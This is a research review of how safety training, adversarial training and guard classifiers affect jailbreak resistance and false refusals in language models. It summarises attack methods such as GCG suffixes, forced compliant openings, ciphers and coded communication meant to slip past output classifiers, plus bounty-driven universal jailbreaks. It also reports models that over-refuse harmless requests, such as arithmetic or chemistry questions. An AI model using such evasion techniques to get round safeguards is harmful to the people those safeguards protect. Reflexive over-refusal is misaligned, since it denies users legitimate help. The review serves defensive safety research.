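Harmful requests consist mostly of harmless words. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for help creating a fake testimonial video. The deception is harmful, but the phrases "Can you help me" and "create a video" are not. A model trained to refuse the whole request can learn to associate all of the request's wording with refusal. Xue and colleagues call the harmless cues with this association refusal triggers.

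The researchers tested the idea by having GPT-4o remove the harm from each training request while keeping as much of the rest as possible. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it legally. They then trained a version of Llama 3 that had already been modified not to refuse. Before training, it refused about 4% of the cleaned-up requests. After training on harmful examples alone, it refused all of the cleaned-up requests. When harmless examples made up 80% of the weight in training, it still refused 71%.

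Refusals became less common as the wording of requests moved further from the training data. GPT-4o rewrote the cleaned-up requests at three levels of similarity, and the refusal rate in the 80% condition fell from 71% to 45% at the most distant level. In a separate test on ordinary prompts, those that a trained Llama 2 model refused had internal representations closer to the triggers than those it answered.

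This account plausibly explains why false refusals grow with the amount of data. Each new harmful example also contains harmless wording, and unless something breaks the association between that wording and refusal, a larger share of ordinary language comes to resemble training examples that ended in refusal. Bianchi and colleagues similarly suggested in 2023 that their training data contained too few harmless prompts that looked harmful.

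If the account is right, a small number of well-chosen harmless examples should reduce false refusals more than a large number of general ones. Xue and colleagues found that a model trained with about 22,000 general instructions refused 96% of a set of school mathematics problems, while one trained with 248 harmless examples matched to the triggers refused 1%. On the harder of the Egida study's two false-refusal sets, matched examples lowered the refusal rate from nearly 100% to 59%, which was still well above the 17% measured before safety training.

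The matched examples also let more harmful requests through than the general instructions did. On one benchmark, harmful requests succeeded 86% of the time before safety training, 1.4% with the general instructions and 8.0% with the matched examples. The 1.4% is weak evidence of better safety, because that model refused even arithmetic. With reinforcement learning, the choice was harder. General instructions cut the success rate on the same benchmark to 8%, while matched examples cut it only to 25%. But the matched examples also sharply reduced false refusals on two of the five harmless test sets, with little change on the other three, where false refusals were already low.

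The difference between general and matched examples may also explain why studies disagree about including harmless data. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues advise against mixing safe examples into the training set, but the WildJailbreak model trained without such examples refused more than half of the disguised harmless prompts. WildJailbreak's harmless examples were designed to resemble harmful ones, and ordinary harmless requests would probably have reduced these refusals much less.

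### Reasons and partial answers

Developers can also change the answers in the training data. In Kim and Kim's table, training Llama on answers that gave only a reason, without a refusal sentence, kept its false refusal rate at around a third regardless of the number of examples. For the other three models, the rate rose by 9 to 15 percentage points between 256 and 2,048 examples, but at every number of examples it stayed lower than with either format that included a refusal sentence.

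Kim and Kim blame false refusals on the fixed sentence at the start of the answer, because a model can learn to produce it in response to a few alarming words. In one experiment, they trained the model on 256 answers that gave only reasons, except that the roughly 51 answers to requests containing the word "shoot" began with a refusal sentence. The model's rate of answering harmless prompts about shooting fell from 88% to 72%. When they attached the refusal sentence to other keywords instead, the rate stayed at 88% or 90%. Starting every safety answer with "Thank you for asking!" also increased false refusals, so the repetition itself seems to cause some of them.

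Specific reasons for refusing worked better than general warnings. Explaining that counterfeiting money is illegal ties the refusal to counterfeiting, while a warning against "this kind of behavior" could apply to anything. With specific reasons, Llama properly answered 75% of the harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, compared with 63% with general warnings.

The effect on safety was mixed but mostly small. On the jailbreak-style benchmarks, Llama complied 20% of the time after training on reasons alone and 21% after training on refusals with reasons. On plain harmful requests, reason-only training sometimes did worse. In the tests of different data sizes, compliance after reason-only training reached 12% on one benchmark but never exceeded 6% with the other two formats.

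A safe completion gives whatever part of the help is safe, rather than only a reason for refusing. Meta asked for something similar from the people writing demonstrations for Llama 2. They were to address any immediate danger, explain the risks, and then add useful information if they could. It is less clear how long this behaviour lasts as refusal data is added. In one example from Meta's test of different amounts of safety data, a user wanted insulting jokes for a comedy roast. The model trained with 25% of the safety data declined to be offensive but offered some milder jokes. The model trained with 50% offered only general advice about being witty.

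One conversation is weak evidence, and none of these size tests varied the number of safe completions. Safe completions might reduce false refusals because, like rationales, they require the model to respond to the content of the request. But they also give the model more chances to reveal something it shouldn't, and a judge that looks only for refusals would count even a harmless partial answer as a successful attack.

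### Which returns diminished

Most of these results fit the claim that each added example removes fewer percentage points than the one before. The Llama 2 and Safety-Tuned LLaMAs tests fit it only loosely, because they measured average scores. Qwen-2.5-7B is a clear exception over the range Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues tested.

There is less evidence that each doubling cuts attack success by a smaller proportion. Kim and Kim tested four sizes, but compliance with plain requests was already so low at the smallest that later changes amounted to a handful of prompts. The best support comes from the mixture-of-experts models. In most settings, going from 25% of the attack samples to all of them, which is two doublings, left average harmlessness across the three attacks about the same, and many attacks still succeeded. This result is for adding more examples of the same attack and may not hold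 for adding new attacks.

None of these studies fitted a curve with a floor. The closest evidence of one comes from the WildJailbreak model trained only on plain examples, which still answered 57.5% of disguised harmful requests. Adding more plain examples only slightly improved resistance to disguised attacks. If this is a floor, it is a limit of plain examples rather than of the model, since training on disguised examples lowered the rate to 2.5%.

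None of the tests of dataset size measured how much harder attackers had to work as the dataset grew. Researchers mostly sent a fixed set of prompts to each model and counted how many succeeded. A model trained on 50,000 examples could therefore score no better than one trained on 2,000, even if a persistent attacker would need many more attempts to break it.

Diminishing returns are clearest when false refusals count against the gains. For Llama-3.1-8B, increasing the number of bare refusal examples from 256 to 2,048 prevented two more harmful answers per hundred AdvBench requests, but it also caused 28 more false refusals per hundred harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

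## Repeated training against automated attacks

Once a model resists a fixed set of attacks, it learns little from training on more of the same. Adversarial training avoids this by generating new attacks after every round and training the model on them. Howe and colleagues made the most detailed measurements of how the returns change. They varied the number of rounds, the size of the model and the strength of the attack, so they could also compare the compute used by the attacker and the defender.

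### The training loop

Howe and colleagues began with language models that they had already trained to sort texts into two classes, such as spam and not spam. Each round of adversarial training then had five steps:

1. Take a random sample of the 20,000 original training texts and, for each one, search for a string of tokens that makes the current model misclassify it.
2. Add 200 of these attacked texts, with their correct labels, to a pool that starts out empty.
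3. Draw 1,000 training examples, up to 800 from the pool and the rest from the original texts.
4. Train the model on them and save a copy for testing.
5. Start again with the new model.

The pool holds no more than 800 texts until the fifth round, so at first the model trains on all of them. After that, sampling favours recent attacks and those the model handled worst. The unattacked texts stop the model from forgetting its original task, and accuracy on them usually stayed level or rose.

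The smallest models went through 60 rounds, those with about a billion parameters went through 8, and the largest went through 5. The researchers then tested the saved copies by attacking 500 texts from outside the training set.

### Models, tasks and attacks

Most of the evidence comes from Pythia, a family of ten models that range from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters in this study. All ten were trained on the same text, so differences in data can't explain differences in robustness between sizes. The researchers also used Qwen2.5, a stronger and more recent family, and adversarially trained its models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

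Four of the six classification tasks use ordinary language: detecting spam, judging whether a film review is positive, and choosing the more helpful or the more harmless of two conversations with an assistant. The other two, checking whether two passwords match and deciding which of two words is longer, are artificial. An attack succeeds if the model's label was right before the attack and wrong after it, so scoring these tasks doesn't require a fallible judge. In a seventh task, chat versions of Qwen2.5 receive harmful requests. That task does require a judge, but the researchers used it only on the released models, without adversarial training.

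All three attacks add a short string to the text. The first is GCG. The second is simpler and tries random tokens until the attack succeeds or the budget runs out. The third, BEAST, builds the string token by token and keeps the most promising candidates at each step.

### What the rounds achieved

Size alone did not reliably protect models. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million, and on word length, size made no difference. Larger chat versions of Qwen2.5 resisted harmful requests better than smaller ones, which Howe and colleagues attributed to the safety training the models had already received. But the benchmark paper *HarmBench* (2024), by Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, found no correlation between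 size and robustness within six families of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, so the Qwen2.5 result can't be a general rule.

Adversarial training made far more difference. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds, when the pool contained only 1,000 attacked texts. Further rounds brought the rate below 5% for models of every size. The gains also held against a GCG search twice as long as the longest one used in training.

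The early rounds of adversarial training took little compute. In one spam test, an attack that used a millionth of the model's pretraining compute on each text succeeded half the time. After adversarial training that used one hundred-thousandth of the pretraining compute, about ten times what the attacker used on a single text, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.

In percentage points, the returns clearly diminished, since the first five rounds cut attack success by at least 70 points and all later rounds combined could cut it by at most 20. It is less clear that attack success was approaching a floor, though an earlier stage of the project had seemed to find one. In *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of up to a billion parameters for 30 rounds, and attack success appeared to level off at a different level for each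 model size, lower for larger models. In a test on film reviews, with a GCG search three times as long as in training, success against the smaller models stayed at around 50% after ten rounds.

In the later study, the attack grew stronger as training went on, and the attack success rate fell below 5% for models of every size. The two studies tested their models differently, but the earlier plateaus probably had more to do with how the small models were trained than with what small models can learn. The 2024 post includes the caveat that the small models had received much less computation than the large ones.

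### Fewer examples, more computation

Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer attacked examples, but they used more computation because every step of searching and training runs through the whole network. The largest Pythia model has about 1,500 times as many parameters as the smallest and went through a twelfth as many rounds, so by a rough estimate it used 130 times as much computation.

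The best model size depends on whether attack examples or computing power is scarcer. A developer who pays people to find jailbreaks may have few examples and plenty of computing power, and should prefer the larger model. If a program finds the attacks, computation is the main cost, and protecting the smaller model takes less of it.

Large and small models improved at about the same rate during adversarial training. Where a large model started out more robust than a small one, it kept its lead, but the gap did not widen.

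### Who has to spend more

Howe and colleagues measured how the compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate grows with the defender's compute. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the slope of this relationship, the exponent s, was below 1 for every model size they plotted. When the defender doubles its compute, the attacker can therefore maintain the same success rate by less than doubling theirs.

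Suppose the slope is 0.5. This value, like the units and starting point in the table, is an assumption chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

| Defender's computation | Attacker's computation for 2% success |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 |
| 2,000 | 1.4 |
| 4,000 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 10 |

If both sides double their spending from the first row, the attacker has 2 units but needs only 1.4 for a 2% success rate, so more than 2% of attacks succeed. The defender has to spend a hundred times as much to make the attacker need ten times as much for the same success rate.

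The researchers are hopeful because larger models took more resources to attack, even when the resources used to defend them stayed the same. If this trend continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more resources than defending it.

In *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, a talk about the project a few months earlier, co-author Gleave (2024) was less hopeful. He said that defence took orders of magnitude more resources than attack, and that this balance changed little with model size. He argued that bigger models are harder to exploit but also more worth exploiting. He was more optimistic about the slope, saying that a defender could double the resources an attacker needs by doubling its own, but the published slopes are less favourable to the defender.

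Curves that move upwards are also easy to overinterpret, because a larger model takes more computation to run, for the attacker as well as the defender. Suppose a model ten times the size of the one in the table needs exactly as many training rounds, and the attacker needs exactly as many search steps. The first row becomes 10,000 units for the defender and 10 for the attacker. If the defender had used 10,000 units on the smaller model, the attacker would have needed only about 3. The larger model's curve is therefore higher when measured in total computation, but the defender still uses a thousand times as much computation as the attacker.

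For attack to require more compute than defence, larger models have to be harder to break than smaller ones after the same number of training rounds, not just require more compute to run. Some were, but mostly because they were already harder to break before adversarial training began. On the spam and word length tasks, Howe and colleagues found that this initial advantage was unreliable or missing. This makes the extrapolation look shaky, especially from models of at most 11.6 billion parameters to much larger ones.

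As long as the slope is below 1, more training at any fixed model size increases the ratio of the defender's compute to the attacker's. Any long-run advantage for the defender would have to come from building ever larger models, which developers mostly do for other reasons.

Even so, the point at which attacker and defender spend the same amount has no special importance. The attacker's figure covers an attack on one text, while the defender spends once to protect the model against everyone. A developer with millions of users might be willing to spend a thousand times what one attack requires. On the other hand, an attacker who finds a jailbreak that works on many requests can share it, so others don't have to repeat the search.

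### How far the results reach

Howe and colleagues adversarially trained only classifiers, so their results apply most directly to guard classifiers and other filters, and less directly to chat models, which can comply with a request in many ways. All the attacks used in training put their string at the end of the text, and the protection didn't reliably carry over to attacks that put it at the beginning.

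The defence takes a lot of compute because GCG, the attack search, has to test many candidate strings. Howe and colleagues note that researchers have since found ways to produce training attacks with less compute, by altering a model's internal representations directly. The slopes might be better for the defender with one of these methods.

They also had to correct their estimates of computation, because their code sometimes undercounted it when they tested the 11.6-billion-parameter model across several processors. For the plot of attack computation on spam, they scaled the estimate up using the known relation between search steps and model size. The correction is reasonable, but it affects the largest model, and trends across model sizes depend heavily on the smallest and largest models.

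### An early loop for chat models

The 2024 *HarmBench* paper had already tried a similar loop, called Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), on a model that writes answers. GCG was the obvious attack to train against, but it took 20 minutes to produce one attack on a 7-billion-parameter model.

R2D2 saves time by reusing attacks. It keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts, and at each training step it picks eight and improves them with five more steps of GCG. It trains the model to make the harmful answer less likely and a fixed refusal sentence more likely, while still answering ordinary requests well. Every 50 steps it replaces a fifth of the pool with fresh prompts. The 500 training steps took 16 hours on eight processors, or 128 processor-hours, while searching from scratch for eight attacks at every step would have taken more than 1,300 processor-hours.

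The GCG attack succeeded 5.9% of the time against the model trained with R2D2, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat. The R2D2 model scored 6.0 out of 10 on a test of general conversation, while a comparable model scored 6.5. R2D2 helped less against attacks that did not resemble GCG, and the researchers suggested training against several kinds of attack at once.

Those figures describe the end of training. Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) reran R2D2 in *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry* and tested the model at several steps during training. They used a fixed set of GCG attacks made in advance and, at three of those steps, new attacks made against the model at that step. The new attacks came from GCG and from AutoDAN, which evolves readable jailbreak prompts by mutation and selection. The last column shows how often the model refused safe prompts that resemble unsafe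 ones.

| Training step | GCG attacks made in advance | New GCG attacks | New AutoDAN attacks | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 100 | 0% | not tested | not tested | 100% |
| 250 | 3.5% | 41.5% | 15.8% | 66.4% |
| 500 | 25.0% | 61.3% | 27.0% | 22.8% |

After 50 training steps, no attacks on the model succeeded, but it also refused every safe prompt, and people rated none of its answers to a separate set of 60 everyday requests as even partly helpful. By step 500, they rated 25% of the answers as clearly helpful, but attacks were working again, so the model had got worse if judged by attack success alone. The most likely explanation is that the part of R2D2 that trains the model on ordinary requests gradually undid its tendency to refuse everything.

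The training still made the model more resistant to the attacks made in advance. At step 500, these succeeded 25% of the time against the R2D2 model, compared with 57.8% against a model trained only on ordinary conversations. Lan and colleagues studied a single model and a single training run, and they trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole network, so their figures may not apply to the original R2D2 model. Their results still show that a curve of attack success can be misleading without a curve of false refusals.

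### Training against a learned attacker

A language model can also learn to write the attacks. It produces readable prompts much faster than GCG produces strings, and it can adapt as the defender improves.

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained one model as both attacker and defender. The model rewrites a plain request as the attacker, then answers the rewritten version as the defender, without seeing the attacker's reasoning. A guard model labels the result, and reinforcement learning updates the model in both roles. Half the starting requests are harmless, and the attacker also wins if the defender refuses one of those, which discourages the defender from refusing everything.

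The researchers compared self-play with ordinary reinforcement learning on a fixed set of attacks. The defender trained on fixed attacks quickly became almost perfect at resisting them, while the self-play defender did worse at first but kept improving. The self-play defender did better on separate tests. Qwen2.5-14B originally complied with 74.2% of the disguised harmful prompts in WildJailbreak, compared with 50.5% after training on fixed attacks and 37.2% after self-play. Both versions also trained on ordinary conversations to preserve general ability, and self-play barely changed how often the model answered harmless requests.

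A flat training curve can therefore simply mean that the model needs new attacks. The model trained on fixed attacks had almost nothing left to learn from them, but it still complied with half of the disguised prompts from outside that set. Self-play kept producing useful examples partly because the attacker had to keep changing its approach. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used the same tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic accounted for more than 30% under self-play.

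Self-play also cut the success rate of PAIR, an attack that rewrites a prompt after each refusal, from 21.8% to 10.8% on the same Qwen model. It helped much less against X-Teaming, in which GPT-4o plans a conversation over several turns. That attack's success rate fell from 76% to 66%.

### What the game theory promises

Liu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to run more rounds. They treat the attacker and defender as players in a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. The defender can always avoid giving a harmful answer by refusing, and if some prompt still drew one, the attacker could do better by switching to that prompt. So at equilibrium the defender's answers to every possible prompt are safe, as judged by the reward model.

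In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) object that this guarantees safety only on average, so individual answers could still be harmful. They use a stricter equilibrium that requires the best possible response to each prompt, which makes every answer the defender might give safe. They also argue that a single model can't play both sides well, because training for the two roles pushes the same weights in opposite directions. They instead train two models in turn, freezing one while the other learns.

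Neither theorem establishes how fast the defender improves or whether training reaches the equilibrium. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that finding the exact equilibrium is generally infeasible for large language models. The guarantees also depend on the reward model's accuracy, because a harmful answer that it rates as safe counts as safe. The theorems give reason to think that a perfect defence could exist for the game as defined, but they have little bearing on how much the next round of training would help.

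### Gains from one cycle to the next

*CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reports results after each of three training cycles. In each cycle, the researchers train an attacker to rewrite harmful requests, without showing it any known jailbreaks. They then train the defender, Llama-3.1-8B, to refuse the rewrites that work. Next, they train the attacker against the improved defender.

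They tested the defender on five kinds of attack that it had not trained on. They scored its answers from 0 to 1, counting refusals as zero and giving more weight to specific and convincing harmful answers, so the score isn't an attack success rate.

| Cycles completed | Average harmfulness score | Change from the previous cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.479 | – |
| 1 | 0.272 | −43% |
| 2 | 0.162 | −40% |
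| 3 | 0.115 | −29% |

Markasserithodi and colleagues describe this as diminishing returns. The absolute gains did shrink with each cycle, from 0.207 to 0.110 to 0.047. The proportional gains also shrank, slightly in the second cycle and more in the third.

But the second cycle doubled the total amount of training, while the third increased it by only half. If the score followed a power law in the number of cycles, the drop from the first cycle to the second would predict a score of about 0.120 after the third. The actual score was slightly better, at 0.115, so each doubling of the training may have reduced the score by the same proportion. Three cycles on one model are too few to be sure, but they don't show the score levelling off at a minimum.

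The results look worse for the defender against the attacker that trained alongside it. That attacker's average score fell from 0.47 in the first cycle to 0.24 in the second, but only to 0.22 in the third. On one of the two sets of requests, it hardly changed between the second and third cycles, going from 0.311 to 0.306. So the defender kept improving against attacks with fixed methods but made little further progress against an attacker that was also training. The attacker got past outright refusal more often in each cycle, but the answers it obtained became vaguer and less convincing.

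The first cycle also had other drawbacks. The defender refused none of 100 ordinary harmless requests, but it answered only 44.4% of 250 safe prompts that sounded dangerous, and did especially badly on games and fiction. Its score on a general conversation test fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10. Markasserithodi and colleagues give these figures only for the first cycle, so the later gains may have come with further losses on these tests.

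*EvoDefense* (2026) reports a clearer plateau. It runs a defence loop for 1, 2, 5 and 10 rounds, and most of the improvement comes from the second round. For one Qwen model, the PAIR attack's success rate fell from 8.1% to 2.8% between the first and second rounds. After two to five rounds, the results levelled off or fluctuated, and one attack's success rate rose from 4.4% to 6.6%. These rates are so low that a few requests could explain much of the change. The method treats the protected model as a black box, so its rounds probably don't retrain the model's weights and may not be comparable with rounds of adversarial training.

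In some runs, attacks succeed more often as training continues. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) describes three runs, each with 24 updates to the attacker and 12 to the defender. The median attack success rate during training rose from about 4% over the first three attacker updates to 40% over the last three. This increase doesn't show that the defender became weaker, because the attacker had improved and had received twice as many updates. To measure how much the defender improved, researchers have to test its earlier and later versions against the same attacks.

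### What the model learns from each attack

How much a round of training helps also depends on the answer the model is trained to give. Most adversarial training pairs each attack with a standard refusal. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026) argue in *Adversarial Self-Distillation* that this mainly teaches the model how to begin its answer. If an attacker forces the answer to open with a few compliant words, a model trained this way often goes on to comply.

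They prove a version of this point. Training on a fixed refusal only tests the model's predictions along that one sentence, so two models could do equally well in training while one always recovers from a compliant opening and the other never does. The proof assumes that a model's behaviour after one opening is independent of its behaviour after another, which isn't true of real networks because they use the same weights for everything. The proof therefore shows that doing well in this training doesn't by itself guarantee recovery, but it doesn't establish whether a real trained model would recover.

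Their alternative lets the attacked model write its own answer, including the harmful parts. A frozen copy of the model receives the original request without the attack, so it tends to refuse. At each token of the harmful answer, training moves the attacked model's prediction towards the frozen copy's, which trains it to stop complying partway through. Each iteration starts with new attacks on the latest version of the model.

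On two models, this method lowered attack success more than a leading form of adversarial training that uses standard refusals. The researchers also forced Qwen2.5-14B to begin its answers with compliant openings, and their version switched to a refusal more often at every opening length they tried. Akhondzadeh and colleagues found that it still refused too many harmless requests.

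## Classifiers trained on synthetic attacks

In adversarial training, the developer has to search for new attacks every time the model improves. Training examples for guard classifiers are easier to produce, because a language model can write attacks in bulk without trying them on the system the classifiers will protect. The developer also controls the number and variety of attacks, so researchers can measure the effect of each separately. Anthropic used this approach for its Constitutional Classifiers, published in January 2025.

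### From written rules to training data

Sharma and colleagues call the classifiers' rules a constitution. It contains one list of forbidden content and another of harmless content. In the constitution for chemical weapons, the harmless list includes the chemistry of baking and writing a film review. It also includes crimes such as phishing and identity theft, because these classifiers only have to recognise chemical weapons.

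A model without safety training writes requests for the categories on both lists, then writes harmful and harmless answers. It still refuses occasionally, so another model filters out the refusals. Translation, paraphrase and known jailbreak techniques, alone or in combination, then change the form of each text but not its meaning. The label stays the same, so one request can supply many training examples.

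The prototype's training data also included attacks from automated red-teaming. The researchers gave a language model descriptions of known jailbreak techniques, and it generated new attacks, some very long or spread over several turns. They also added ordinary harmless text so that the training data would include normal requests as well as synthetic ones.

Adding synthetic examples from the harmless half of the constitution to a training set that already contained the ordinary pool improved robustness by more than 40%. These examples helped because the researchers set the blocking threshold to keep false refusals low. If a classifier gives high scores to innocent chemistry questions, the researchers have to raise the threshold, and more attacks get through. Harmless examples that resembled attacks had a similar benefit for the WildJailbreak models.

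More attack data did not always help. Examples from automated red-teaming improved the prototype classifier, but Sharma and colleagues left them out of a later version because the supposedly harmless ones were too close to the forbidden categories and made the training data noisy. They also warn that poor attacks can make a classifier worse, and recommend checking that each attack gets a harmful answer from a model without safeguards.

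### A different task from refusing

To refuse a harmful request, a model has to recognise it however the attacker disguises it. An output classifier checks the model's answer instead. Role play, a foreign language and a gibberish suffix may all lead the model to write much the same instructions, and the classifier only has to recognise those. The classifier also doesn't have to answer other requests well. Sharma and colleagues turned to classifiers partly because, in their early experiments, training a model on successful attacks did not reliably protect it in new settings, such as code instead of ordinary text.

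Chatbots show their answers as they write them, so the output classifier can't wait for the end. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate crosses the threshold. Training minimises this loss, which penalises bad estimates at every point in the text:

L = λ·L_NTP + Σₜ BCE(y, pₜ)

Here y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and pₜ is the classifier's estimate after t tokens. The binary cross-entropy, BCE, grows as the estimate moves away from the correct label. L_NTP is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly, which helps prevent overfitting, and λ sets its weight.

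A classifier that can stop an answer partway through may still act too late. In a test with 10,000 jailbreak attempts, the user would already have seen harmful information in 1.17% of them by the time the output classifier stopped the answer.

Attackers can also try to hide the answer from the classifier, for instance by having the model write it in code. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication, even if the hidden content is harmless.

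### Size, data and variety

Sharma and colleagues ran separate experiments on classifier size, the amount of training data and the number of transformations. They measured the share of attacks a classifier caught (its true positive rate) while holding false positives to fixed limits. Unlike the models in many refusal-training studies, a classifier therefore could not improve its score just by blocking more of everything.

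| What varied | Range | What stayed fixed | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier size | Five sizes | Amount of training data and training settings | Consistent improvement |
| Training data | From 1/64 of the dataset to all of it | Starting model | Substantial improvement |
| Transformations | 1 to 66 for input classifiers, 0 to 11 for output classifiers | A quarter of the full training data | General improvement |

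Larger classifiers consistently caught more attacks. Among input classifiers, the larger ones also had a smaller gap between performance on all attacks and performance on held-out attacks, which used transformations missing from training. In another test, larger classifiers generally raised fewer false alarms on chemistry questions at the same level of robustness. Size helped more clearly here than in the *HarmBench* comparison of chat models, probably because every classifier had the same targeted training.

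The data experiment covers six doublings, far more than the Egida study covered beyond its supposed plateau, and more data brought substantial gains over that range. But Sharma and colleagues did not fit a formula to the results, so they don't estimate a power law or a floor. The true positive rate can't exceed 100%, so its curve must flatten eventually, even if each doubling of the data keeps halving the share of attacks the classifier misses.

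In the transformation experiment, the amount of training data stayed the same, so greater variety probably meant fewer examples of each disguise, but it still generally helped. In the Egida study, adding attack styles made no significant difference, but those models had already had extensive safety training. Sharma and colleagues started from a model with no such training, and found that prior safety training made classifiers worse. That training may have taught the model a broader definition of harm than the one in the constitution.

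Output classifiers unexpectedly did better on the held-out attacks than on the full set. Sharma and colleagues suggest two reasons. The new transformations changed the requests, but the resulting answers weren't necessarily unlike those in the output classifier's training data. Some of the held-out jailbreaks also made the guarded model give garbled answers, which may have looked more suspicious. The output classifiers' held-out score is therefore weak evidence that they can handle new kinds of attack. The input classifiers' score is better evidence because they processed the unfamiliar transformed requests directly.

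### A thousand variants of one attack

A developer who discovers a new jailbreak may have only one example of it. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model could turn that example into enough training data to stop the whole strategy. The paper's term for generating this data is "proliferation".

The researchers used six attack strategies, including ciphers, many-example prompts and gradual escalation. For each strategy, Llama-3.1-70B summarised how the observed attack worked and then wrote similar attacks for other harmful requests. The researchers trained an input classifier, Llama Guard 2, on these attacks and used it to protect GPT-4o and two small open models. They tested it on new attacks of the same kind and on new variants of each strategy. For example, the training ciphers were ASCII codes and the Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter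 along the alphabet, and the new variant was Morse code.

Attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average with one observed attack per strategy and no generated variants. The rate fell to about 1.3% with 1,000 attempts per strategy to generate variants.

This comparison is unusually well controlled because Peng and colleagues kept the size of the training set constant, repeating examples when they had fewer variants. The ninefold drop therefore came from having more distinct attacks, not from training on more items. The researchers also adjusted the classifier's threshold to keep its refusal rate where it had been before training. However, they took the harmless conversations used in training from the same source as those used to measure false refusals, so the false-refusal rate may be higher on conversations from other sources.

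How much the variants helped depended on how the researchers used them. Among the defences that did not retrain the guard model, filters that search for suspicious text patterns and a simpler classifier that compares numerical summaries of prompts roughly halved attack success as the number of variants rose. A defence that adds protective instructions to each prompt hardly improved. It had beaten the retrained guard when there were no variants, but ended up behind it.

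Generating more variants helped more than using a better model to generate them. Replacing the weakest generator with the strongest, among models of 8 to 405 billion parameters, lowered attack success against the retrained guard by about 40%, but not every step up in model strength lowered it.

All of these tests used strategies the classifier had seen at least once, so they measure how well synthetic data covers variants of a known attack but not how well it protects against an entirely new attack family. Liang and colleagues' results suggest that more samples of one attack may do little against a new family.

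### Automated tests of the whole system

In an automated test of Constitutional Classifiers, Sharma and colleagues generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts and tried them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without the classifiers. The classifiers reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

All the attacks aimed at ten questions about chemical weapons. They combined techniques from published work, internal testing and text transformations, and some targeted classifiers specifically. The researchers dropped any prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from a model without safety training, which partly explains why the unguarded success rate was so high. A jailbreak counted as successful if the answer covered at least a quarter of the topics in an unrestricted model's answer, including at least two harmful ones.

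Sharma and colleagues chose the pair of blocking thresholds that caught the most attacks in their jailbreak dataset while staying within limits on false refusals. If the headline result came from the same attacks, this choice would have inflated it, though probably only slightly, because there were only two thresholds and thousands of prompts.

The classifiers raised the refusal rate on 5,000 ordinary Claude conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. This increase was not statistically significant. Running them increased computation by 23.7%.

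False alarms were more common than average in chemistry. On 1,000 real conversations about chemistry, Claude itself refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers also blocked 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, but only 1.5% of those in an easier test. As with refusal training, the false alarms were concentrated on requests that resembled harmful ones.

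### Human testers against the prototype

Before those automated tests, Anthropic had paid outsiders to attack a prototype. It invited 405 people, and about 183 actively took part. Sharma and colleagues estimate the participants' total time at 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), which is why they usually describe it as more than 3,000 hours.

The testers were looking for a universal jailbreak, one strategy that would get detailed answers to all ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They could earn up to $15,000. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. When the answers had to be about as detailed as the unrestricted model's, the most successful tester got answers to six questions, and only by combining several reports.

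The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, so no developer could have released it in that form. The 0.38-point increase in refusals comes from a later version, which was trained on different rules and was never attacked by the people who tested the prototype. The two most quoted results, withstanding thousands of hours of attacks and hardly ever blocking harmless requests, therefore come from different systems.

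To compare defences, Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the testers' prompts. The prompts succeeded 16% of the time against a model without safety training and 14% against one with it. An input classifier reduced the rate to 2%, and adding an output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The rate was low even without safety training because many testers had altered the questions to get past the classifiers, sometimes changing their meaning.

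An improved set of classifiers stopped even more of these attacks while refusing only about 1.74% of ordinary traffic, so the prototype's 44% refusal rate apparently wasn't necessary to stop this sample. But the testers had designed their attacks against the prototype, and might have found different ones if they had targeted the improved classifiers.

The choice of a universal jailbreak as the target also matters. Someone who needs one harmful answer benefits from repeated attempts, but someone who needs help with fifty steps has to succeed at every one. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model based on their best tester. They assume that a detailed answer gives a 95% chance of completing a step and a partial answer gives 50%, and that the attacker gets detailed answers 60% of the time and partial ones otherwise. The chance of completing a step is then

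0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

The attacker's chance of completing all fifty steps is 0.77⁵⁰, or about two in a million, with classifiers and 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, without them. This calculation assumes that steps are independent and that the attacker can't recover from a mistake, so the exact figures mean little. But a defence that often leaks partial answers could still be valuable against a long project.

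### The public demonstration

In February 2025, Anthropic invited anyone to attack a system guarded by classifiers for a week. Sharma and colleagues report that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got the system to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them found a universal jailbreak, and another found a borderline one.

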